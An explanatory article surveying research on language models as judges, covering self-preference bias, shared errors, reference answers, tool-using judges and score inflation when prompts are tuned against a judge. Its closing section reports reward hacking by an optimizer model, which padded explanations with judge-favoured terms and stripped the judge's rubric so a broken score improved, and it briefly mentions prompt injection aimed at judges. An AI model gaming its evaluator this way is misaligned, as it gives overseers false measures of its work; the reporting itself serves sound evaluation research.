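Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of about the same quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models judged its own answers against equal ones, reading every pair in both orders. A model's vote for itself counted only if the model chose its own answer both times.

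As a baseline, the same judge compared equal answers by two other models. The researchers named one of the two as the target in advance and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. The bias is the first share minus this baseline share.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the largest bias toward its own answers. It chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight of the twenty models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three did neither.

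More accurate judges were not less biased. The researchers also gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and 13 models picked the better one at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. A model's bias also can't be predicted from its predecessor's. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and the later DeepSeek-V3.2 both picked the better answer 82% of the time, but their biases were 0.024 and 0.226 respectively.

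The baseline does not subtract a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for lists, though Yang, Hu and colleagues meant it to. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so a liking for lists raises the count when the target has a list and lowers it when the other answer does. Averaged over many pairs, the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, whatever its tastes. A judge that likes lists and also writes them will therefore still register as favouring itself. Llama-3.2-3B looks fair, with a bias of −0.001, but its baseline is only 0.7% because it rarely gave the same verdict in both orders.

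The judgment that two answers are equal is also imprecise. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, which is twice the tolerance for calling two answers equal. Human experts sorted a sample of cases chosen for being close in quality, and their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs. Some of the measured bias, in both directions, is probably a real difference in quality that the two models' scores did not capture.

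The researchers also tested a remedy on the four models with the largest positive bias. They had the judge choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and used the majority choice instead of one overall verdict. Bias fell by 31.5% on average. Most of that came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while bias in the other three fell by an average of less than 20%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

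### Judges that can't tell which answer is right

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer to a maths problem over a rival's correct one may be unable to tell which is correct, since it couldn't solve the problem itself. Earlier studies counted such votes as self-preference, but the judge might have voted for any model's wrong answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for judge quality to test this. They kept the rival's correct answer, replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer by a different model, and asked the judge again. Only the surplus counts as self-preference:

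self-preference = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

For example, on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0% and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 43%. The difference is 19.3 points, less than a third of what the older method would have shown.

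The researchers applied the control to four earlier studies with 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the average self-preference of eleven judges fell from 39% to a surplus of 2 points, and only two judges still had a significant surplus. On MMLU, the average fell from 49% to a surplus of 7 points, but seven of the eleven judges still had a significant surplus. In a test with news summaries, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more willing to vote for another model's inferior summary than for their own.

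The surplus on MMLU grows with model size. Among the Qwen2.5 judges it rises at every step, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest, and Llama 3.3 70B has the highest, at 23.3. Large models make fewer mistakes, so the last two figures rest on only 50 and 58 questions, but they are consistent with Yang, Hu and colleagues' finding that greater ability does not protect a judge from this problem.

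Even the surplus could arise without self-preference. A model that answered "C" because it judged C correct will vote for C whoever wrote it, and another model's wrong answer may have been B. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were less precise but pointed the same way, so some models do seem to prefer their own text even after controlling for both errors and the choice of wrong answer, though far less than the raw figures suggested.

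### The same answer before eight judges

Another way to control for answer quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, using medical questions and much newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which. The main measure is the average rank the other seven models gave an answer minus the rank its own author gave it.

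On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did, in a ranking where an answer can move by at most seven. All eight judges favoured themselves. The published win rates and bias figures also make it possible to work out where each model's answers stood with both kinds of judge:

| Model | Average place, outside judges | Average place, own judge | Difference | Rivals ranked below its own answer |
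|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Going by the last column, Claude Opus 5 would be the most biased judge, but the outside judges also rated its answers the best. The difference column can understate Opus's bias, because its answers already ranked second on average. Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by nearly that much. The size of the difference therefore doesn't rank the judges by how biased they are.

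A model can favor its own answers when it ranks them, even if it gives them low scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the outside judges did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that the model underrated its own answers, when it may score all answers strictly.

Two changes to the set-up made little difference. When the researchers removed the rubric on 100 of the questions, the average bias was 1.26 places. When they revealed each answer's author to the judges, on 200 questions, the average fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Bias persisted but was smaller in 200 simulated consultations between a model and a patient, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judge saw.

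The judges favoured their own answers without seeing any names, so they must have been responding to something in the text. Ansari and colleagues suggest style, formatting or habits of reasoning. A model's medical opinions could also cause this, because a model that considers one drug the best first choice will recommend it when answering and reward it when grading. Comparing grades for the same answer removes differences in quality but not differences of opinion. The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so in some of these cases the model that wrote the answer may have been right and the other seven wrong.

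### Taking the writing away, and naming the author

If self-preference works through the text, it should weaken when models have no text of their own to recognise. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences instead of writing. Each model picked 20 sentences, thirty times, and all ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, such as originality and coherence. The models had recognisable tastes, but they all chose from the same sentences.

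Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Much of this difference was deserved. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the researchers found an advantage of 0.18 points for a judge's own selections. This advantage dropped to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

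That is an average, and individual judges varied widely around it. When the analysis allowed each judge its own bias, those biases varied by roughly half a point from judge to judge. Some judges probably still favoured their own selections while others marked them down, as in Yang, Hu and colleagues' results.

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. A selection labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than the same selection labelled as the work of "another language model". The selection's true source had no measurable effect. All ten judges gave higher scores when the selection was labelled as their own. Compared with no label, six of them both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label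 raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility.

This seems to contradict the medical study, where showing the authors' names slightly reduced the bias, but the labels differed. The label "your own" directly identifies the work as the judge's, whereas a model may not recognize a name such as "GPT-5.6 Terra" as its own, and a name also carries its owner's reputation. The practical risk is greatest in systems where a model writes a draft and then grades it in the same conversation, because it can see that it wrote the draft.

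The bias that remains after all these controls varies by judge and by task. It is weak or absent where answers are easy to verify, and it can favor or penalize the judge's own answers. It does most harm when a developer is choosing between models and one of the candidates is also the judge. If the shop compares this week's bot with last week's and both run on the same model as the judge, self-preference raises both scores and largely cancels out of the comparison, but each bot's pass rate is still too high.

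### Relatives and students

Having a different model from the same developer do the grading may not be enough to avoid self-preference. In the medical study, judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. But that figure includes each judge's own answers, so it can't show whether judges also favour other models in their family.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, using models that can read images. Twelve models captioned 4,500 pictures and then scored one another's captions. The researchers put the average scores in a table with a column for each judge and a row for each captioner. They rescaled every column to make strict and lenient judges comparable, then every row to make good and bad captioners comparable. The rescaled scores show which judges are unusually generous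 to which captioners, but not by how many points.

All twelve judges rated their own output unusually favorably. Four of the models build on Qwen, and when these judged one another, the judge favored the other model in nine of the twelve pairings. That is only suggestive, as twelve coin flips would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 clearly favored two later LLaVA models. One of them reuses a component of LLaVA-1.5 and some of its training data, which would explain similar preferences.

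A judge can also be related to a model it grades without their names showing it. Developers often train a smaller model, the student, on answers written by a larger one, the teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that a judge tends to favour its own students, an effect they called preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another.

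The leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with its average win rate from that teacher and the rival student's teacher. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6%. If a student's average win rate was 50%, its own teacher gave it about 62% and the other teacher about 38%. Both teachers judged the same answers, so a difference in quality can't explain the gap.

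The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant. It was still 19% to 22% when the student learned from a model that had itself learned from the judge. It was 8.9% when the judge and the teacher were different models of the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and 2.8% when they came from different series by the same company. The effect also grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

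With GPT-4o and Llama as the two teachers, however, the score was close to zero for both small models. Those judges could still be biased, because the score measures a difference between two judges and would also be near zero if GPT-4o and Llama had the same preferences.

The teacher models couldn't identify their students' answers when asked to, but a small classifier could tell the three kinds of student apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers evidently had recognisable traits inherited from the teachers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human verdicts, instructing the judge to avoid the bias did not reduce it, while adjusting the judge's scores with a set of held-out examples reduced it from 17.8 to 7.3 points. A team that trains its own support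 bot on a vendor's answers should therefore avoid using that vendor's models as judges, though teams that download a ready-made model often can't find out which models its training answers came from.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge that doesn't favour its own output can still make the same errors as the model it grades. Suppose a shop's customer service bot says that returns are free, as they are at many large shops, but this shop charges for postage. A judge that hasn't been given the shop's policy may have learned the same assumption from similar training data, and so pass the reply.

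In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, the questions have three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs of the 71 models agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

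In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The judge would get 80 right, and it passes any answer that matches its own. Both are right on 65 questions and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of those 15, the judge passes 65 + 5 = 70 answers, which happens to be the correct total. If they do so on 60%, it passes 65 + 9 = 74. That score is only four points too high, but the judge has passed nine of the 30 wrong answers.

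Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used the best model from each company as the judge. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, although the procedure gave them no way to favour any model. They underrated stronger models, because a judge can't give credit for a correct answer that it classifies as wrong. Some of the apparent preference for models from the same company may therefore come from errors the models share.

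Switching to a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. On HELM, after controlling for accuracy, pairs of models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more than other pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect, and the best models shared the most errors. The questions may explain part of this. The researchers acknowledge that some wrong options are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also look like an error shared by every model that knew the right answer.

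In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) linked the errors that models share to judges' verdicts on written answers. Their measure of similarity works like Cohen's kappa, except that chance agreement is the level expected from the two models' accuracies if their mistakes were independent. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, then had 39 models answer the same questions in their own words and nine judges mark those answers without an answer key.

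Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was lowest for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the largest judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, above Llama 3.1 70B. It marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's as correct, but in the multiple-choice version, which has an answer key, they had scored 41% and 51% respectively.

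Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, but newer evidence is consistent with them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. Using each vendor's more capable tier didn't change this. The judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with the human labels, which limits how much a second judge can add. The cause is unclear. The judges may have read the rubric too literally or learned the same habits in training, or the human labels may have been wrong where the raters disagreed.

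Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades, using items with known answers. For the shop, this means validating the judge again whenever the bot moves to a new underlying model. The same judge may share more mistakes with the new bot than with the old one, which would raise the pass rate even if the replies were no better.

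## What a judge can check when given answers, evidence or tools

Developers can make a judge rely less on opinion by giving it a correct answer, the source material behind that answer, or tools for looking things up. For example, giving the judge the shop's policy is a better remedy for shared mistakes than switching to another vendor's judge, because a judge with the policy only has to compare two texts. The test then depends on whoever or whatever supplied the material.

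### Judging a question the judge can't answer

Without reference answers, evidence or tools, a judge has to work out for itself which answer is right. If it can't, it has to choose on other grounds, such as how thorough or confident each answer looks. This competence problem tends to be hard to see on ordinary benchmarks, because correct answers are often better written too.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) designed *JudgeBench* to test whether a judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one. They took hard questions with known answers from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. Since one model wrote both answers, they are similar in style, and a judge that favours its own writing has no reason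 to prefer either. They also dropped answers that the automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their formatting, since a judge might have spotted those without solving the problem.

Each judge reads every pair in both orders, and a pair counts as wrong if the judge's two verdicts conflict. In the original tests, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9% at its highest setting, and the best judges of 2026 score higher.

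Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's result as only slightly better than random guessing, but their scoring is stricter than this description suggests. A judge that guessed at random on each reading would choose correctly both times on only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. A score near 50% could come from a judge with a steady preference for something unrelated to correctness, or from one that is right on some pairs and contradicts itself on others.

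The researchers also had four models solve the questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of them and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. These scores are similar only on average. All four models were better at solving programming problems than at judging solutions to them (88.1% against 64.3% for Claude), but in maths they were better at judging. This may be because an error in algebra can be visible on the page, whereas a bug may only show when the program runs.

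Judges have particular trouble grading their own model's answers. On a second set of 270 pairs, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell to 44.8%. GPT-4o's score fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%, so the new pairs were not much harder in general. If the shop's bot and judge run on the same model, the judge is probably weakest on the questions that the bot gets wrong.

### Reference answers

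Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much a reference answer helps a judge that can't solve the question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200. Three people marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect using the reference answer, and the researchers left out the 14% of responses that got no clear verdict.

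Five of the six models then served as judges. Each judged pairs of one correct and one incorrect response with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, or with the expert's. The judges had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate those each judge had got right from those it got wrong. The table shows the agreement (Cohen's κ) between three of the judges and the human labels.

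| Judge | Its own answer to the question | κ, no reference | κ, own answer as reference | κ, expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

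On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, giving it an expert's reference answer raised κ from 0.30 to 0.83. Giving it its own answer lowered κ from 0.30 to 0.16, though the margins of error overlap. None of the five judges did better with their own answers on questions they had got wrong. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 test, GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when the prompt included its own solution, but it could solve those problems. When a judge gets a question wrong, the same technique makes it grade other answers against its own mistake.

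Reference answers in published benchmarks can be wrong too. MT-Bench comes with reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 for maths and reasoning were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. To measure the effect on judges, they edited expert references to end in a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, κ for the five judges together was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. Some judges noticed the error and overruled the reference, but usually they didn't. The judge will also start failing correct replies if the shop changes its window from 60 days to 30 and forgets to update the reference.

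When a judge is given a reference answer, the grade depends less on the judge and more on the person who wrote or approved the answer. The finance questions took about an hour each to write, clean and check, or roughly 160 hours for the set. A faster option is to have a model draft the references and a person verify them. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, verified GPT-4o references gave a κ of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for the experts' references. A team can recover some of the cost of references by using a smaller judge, because a small model with a good reference can judge better than GPT-4o without one. The team can run a model the size of Qwen 2.5 7B on its own computers, which also makes it less dependent on a vendor.

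### Matching answers instead of judging them

When a question has one correct answer, the judge may only need to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) proposed this as a replacement for multiple-choice tests. The evaluated model answers the question in its own words, without seeing the options. A second model, the matcher, compares that answer with the correct option.

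The researchers argue, in part, that models can pass multiple-choice tests without knowing the answers. They trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, which usually offers ten options, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. On a revised version of TruthfulQA, which offers two, it was right 83% of the time.

They then measured how well each grading method agreed with a program that checks answers to MATH, a set of problems. They used Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as κ does. Multiple choice reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the model couldn't solve unaided. DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, reached 0.72 when judging without a reference answer and 0.98 when matching answers against one. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 400 times smaller, reached 0.97 at matching.

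People graded 800 ordinary-language responses on each of two science and general-knowledge benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The best models at matching responses to a reference answer agreed with a person about as well as a second person did. Models judging without a reference did much worse, and over 80% of the errors made by the strongest of them were wrong answers marked correct. Because the human graders also worked from the reference answers, this result shows that the matching models compare answers accurately, but it can't reveal mistakes in the reference answers themselves. Trust in such a test therefore depends almost entirely on whoever wrote those answers.

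Matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with a large model as the matcher, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider, and this offset the cost of the extra model call. The main drawback is that many questions have to be removed because they make sense only alongside their options or have several correct answers. Removing them cut the benchmarks by more than half and left a higher proportion of science and engineering questions.

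Judges given reference answers still make mistakes, and those mistakes can be mostly in one direction. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, a freely downloadable judge with reference answers agreed with people on 92.7% of 300 responses. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, a judge with the official answers agreed with people on 88.3%. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all responses, typically because a correct answer was less specific than the official one, and wrongly passed only 0.9%. The evaluated model's accuracy was 72.0% when graded by people and would have been 62.1% when graded by this judge. That bias matters less for comparing two versions of a bot than for reporting how often the bot is right, unless one version gives shorter answers.

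Partial credit is harder to grade. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) gave judges the correct answer and asked them to grade responses as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human grade on 68.7% of 330 responses, and on 83.9% when "correct" and "incomplete" counted as the same grade. The correct answer includes the detail that an incomplete response left out, but not how much that detail matters, so the judge still has to decide that.

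Many useful tasks have no single correct answer, but an expert can write a checklist of what any good answer must contain. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) provides such checklists for 413 business decisions, such as restructuring a team under German employment law, with 5 to 10 requirements each. Experts also graded the answers, which came from six models. When the researchers ranked the models' answers by each expert's checklist marks, two experts' rankings correlated at 0.43, compared with 0.34 when the experts ranked the answers by preference. The checklists therefore reduced disagreement, but the experts still differed considerably. Grading the six long answers to one question took about five hours, and all the grading took over 4,000 hours. A judge could apply the same checklists with far less labour, but Arnal and colleagues concluded that automatic grading fell short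 of the experts on these tasks.

### Source material

A shop's bot answers from documents, so the judge can have them too. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested the effect of this by keeping the judge and its prompt the same and changing only the material it saw. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, since admitting uncertainty looks careful. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

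Three judges graded 1,100 claims, half of which were supported by a source document. Their scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. A low score without the document is almost guaranteed, because nobody can tell whether an unseen document supports a claim. A more useful result is that the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the document scored at most 0.022 higher than either of the other two.

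A judge can find most errors with a small part of the source. In a test with 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors that people had marked, compared with 92.7% with the full source, but its false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the sentences of the full source and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88 and lowered detection by half a point. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the real source lowered detection by 2 to 5 points. When given the source for a different question, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source.

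Extra material can also make a judge less accurate, even when the material is correct. A judge checking news summaries wrongly flagged 80% of the accurate sentences when it had only the summary, 31% when it also had the article, and 70% when it had the article and a second summary written by a person. The judge seems to have treated true sentences as errors because the human summary didn't include the same facts, but a good summary leaves out most of the article. On questions with one correct answer, giving the judge a reference answer as well as the source raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05. The shop could safely give its judge "30 days from delivery" as a reference, but a sample apology letter might lead it to mark down every apology written differently.

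The length of the evidence also limits what a judge can check. On summaries of long documents, giving the judge the whole document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and having it restate the document first lowered accuracy to 0.665. Selecting passages for the judge may therefore be necessary as well as cheaper.

Most of the detailed figures come from a single run with one judge. The detection rates also depend on a small model that decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. Under a stricter method, which credited any complaint that quoted the faulty text, the judge was slightly better at finding errors without the source than with it. The researchers wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the required threshold, so the contrasts are more trustworthy than the exact numbers. The benefit of supplying the document does not depend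 on the small model's matching, and it appeared in all eleven collections of claims in the price comparison.

When a judge is given source material, its verdict depends on whoever or whatever selected that material. Suppose the shop's search system finds last year's returns page, the bot answers "60 days" from it, and the test program gives the judge the same page. Even a careful judge will pass the reply, because it agrees with the page. This kind of test is useful for checking whether the bot sticks to what it found, but it can't show whether the bot found the right thing. To catch the error, the developer has to take the policy from somewhere other than the bot's search and keep that copy up to date.

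When the grader has the source, it may not need to be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues also tried a small model that only decides whether one statement follows from another, and combined its results in a graph linking claims to evidence. On 390 answers, this method found 92.7% of the marked errors, against 91.5% for the large language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries, flagging 92% of the correct ones, because it treated paraphrases as unsupported. It is therefore better suited to checking a bot that repeats facts from a policy than one that condenses long documents.

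### Judges that use tools

Suppose a customer asks for a refund and the bot replies, "Done, you'll have the money within five days." The conversation can't show whether the refund went through. The shop can give the judge tools to gather evidence before giving a verdict, so that it can look up the order, find the delivery date, open the current policy, count the days, and check the payment system for a refund. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the judge chooses a check, receives the result, adds it to its earlier findings, and either checks something else or gives a verdict. The survey excludes systems that only ask several models for an overall score and count the votes.

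In a sample of 34 tool-using judges, the tools were mostly for running code and searching. Some systems choose tools by fixed rules, for example by sending every arithmetic claim to a calculator. Others first try to judge from the text and search only if the evidence seems insufficient. Others use each result to decide what to check next. CodeVisionary, which judges programming work, runs the program, analyses its code, tries its interface and looks up web pages before giving a score.

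On standard benchmarks, tools have not consistently made judges better. You et al. compared five tool-using or multi-part judges with three ordinary reasoning judges, most of them built on small models. TIR-Judge, which can run code while it reasons, scored 83.7% on RM-Bench, a test of whether judges can detect subtle errors despite differences in style, while the best judge without tools scored 73.9%. On JudgeBench, however, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best judge without tools 67.7%. TIR-Judge was more than ten points behind in the maths part of JudgeBench, even though running code ought to help with calculation. The other four tool-using or multi-part judges did worse than the best judge without tools on both benchmarks.

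These results don't isolate the effect of the tools, because the judges also differ in their underlying models and training. The benchmarks are a poor test of the refund case, where the deciding fact is in a database. They consist of pairs of finished texts, many of which a judge can assess without looking anything up.

*OpenComputer* (2026) tests agents that operate desktop software. Its judge first reads the record of what the agent thought and did, and picks out the steps most likely to contain evidence for each requirement. It then decides from what was visible at those steps. On 120 completed tasks, the judge agreed with people on 95, while a program that inspected the final state of the software agreed with them on 113. Choosing which steps to look at didn't help the judge when the evidence wasn't on the screen. For example, a terminal window shows only the last few lines of output,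 and a 3D scene can look right when its settings are wrong.

Small error rates also add up over a task. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual requirements but on only 79% of whole tasks. If a task passes only when every requirement is met, and errors are independent, a judge that is right on 92.2% of requirements will get all three verdicts right on 78% of tasks with three requirements. Errors add up in the same way when a judge makes a long series of checks.

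A judge that uses tools can go wrong if the tools return bad information or if it misreads what they return. A search may find an outdated page, or a query may go to a test copy of the order database that has no refunds in it. You et al. warn that a verdict can look well supported even when an earlier step went wrong, so developers need to inspect the checks as well as the result. Web pages and files can also contain text that instructs the judge to pass the answer. A judge that can write to a database could change the record it is supposed to inspect, which read-only access would prevent.

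Each check adds time and at least one more model call, and later checks often have to wait for earlier ones. Live sources also make results harder to compare from week to week, because a page may have changed even if the bot hasn't. For the refund, though, every test needs the same few lookups. The test program can run them and put the order record and the policy paragraph into the judge's prompt, so the judge only has to compare the bot's reply with them.

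## What happens when a system is tuned against its judge

Developers use a test suite's score to change a system as well as to measure it. The shop's developer might write twenty versions of the bot's instructions and keep the one with the highest pass rate. A judge accurate enough for measuring a system may not be accurate enough for choosing between versions, because picking the highest score also favours the versions that the judge overrates most.

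Suppose the judge passes every correct reply and one in ten wrong replies, but nine in ten wrong replies if they cite a section of the returns policy. The current bot never cites sections and gets 80% of its replies right, so the judge passes 82% of them and misgrades 2%. A new version always cites a section but gets only 75% right. The judge passes 97.5% of its replies (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.9) and misgrades 22.5%, so the developer keeps the new version even though it is worse. Last month's validation of the judge showed 98% agreement and didn't reveal this problem, because none of the replies in it cited a section.

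### Luck in the winning score

Selection inflates scores even when the grading is perfect. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks with known answers. Each round produced four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. When the program used 16 test questions to choose, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 questions never used for selection. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In runs where the researchers checked every rewrite on the 600 questions, most rewrites after the first round made the instructions worse.

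Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve results over whole runs. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions did help. It removed the average bias from the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

A larger suite reduces the inflation due to luck, but it can't correct a judge's consistent bias. In the returns example, the version that cites sections would win on a thousand cases as easily as on twenty.

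### Eleven failures in a prompt-tuning system

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such loops in commercial use. One model, the optimizer, rewrote a prompt, and a program tested the new version and kept it if it scored better. Nine of the ten test suites covered contracts and compliance documents, and the tenth covered code quality. Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure in four classes, but the catalogue has twelve entries.

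| Class | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | 4 | The judge gave a code library 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling, though the code silently discarded every error |
| Test program and metric | 3 | The scoring script crashed on correct answers because they arrived as a list |
| Reference labels | 2 | One case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation |
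| Reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better) | 3 | The optimizer had the agent fill its explanations with terms the judge favoured, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% while the agent became no better at finding defects |

In one early run, Wahi was tuning the judge itself. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimizer rewrote its prompt to reduce the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, after which the judge wrote loose prose without any of the required rating fields. The test program couldn't read this, so it silently entered a 3 for everything. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program promoted the prompt with no rubric, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

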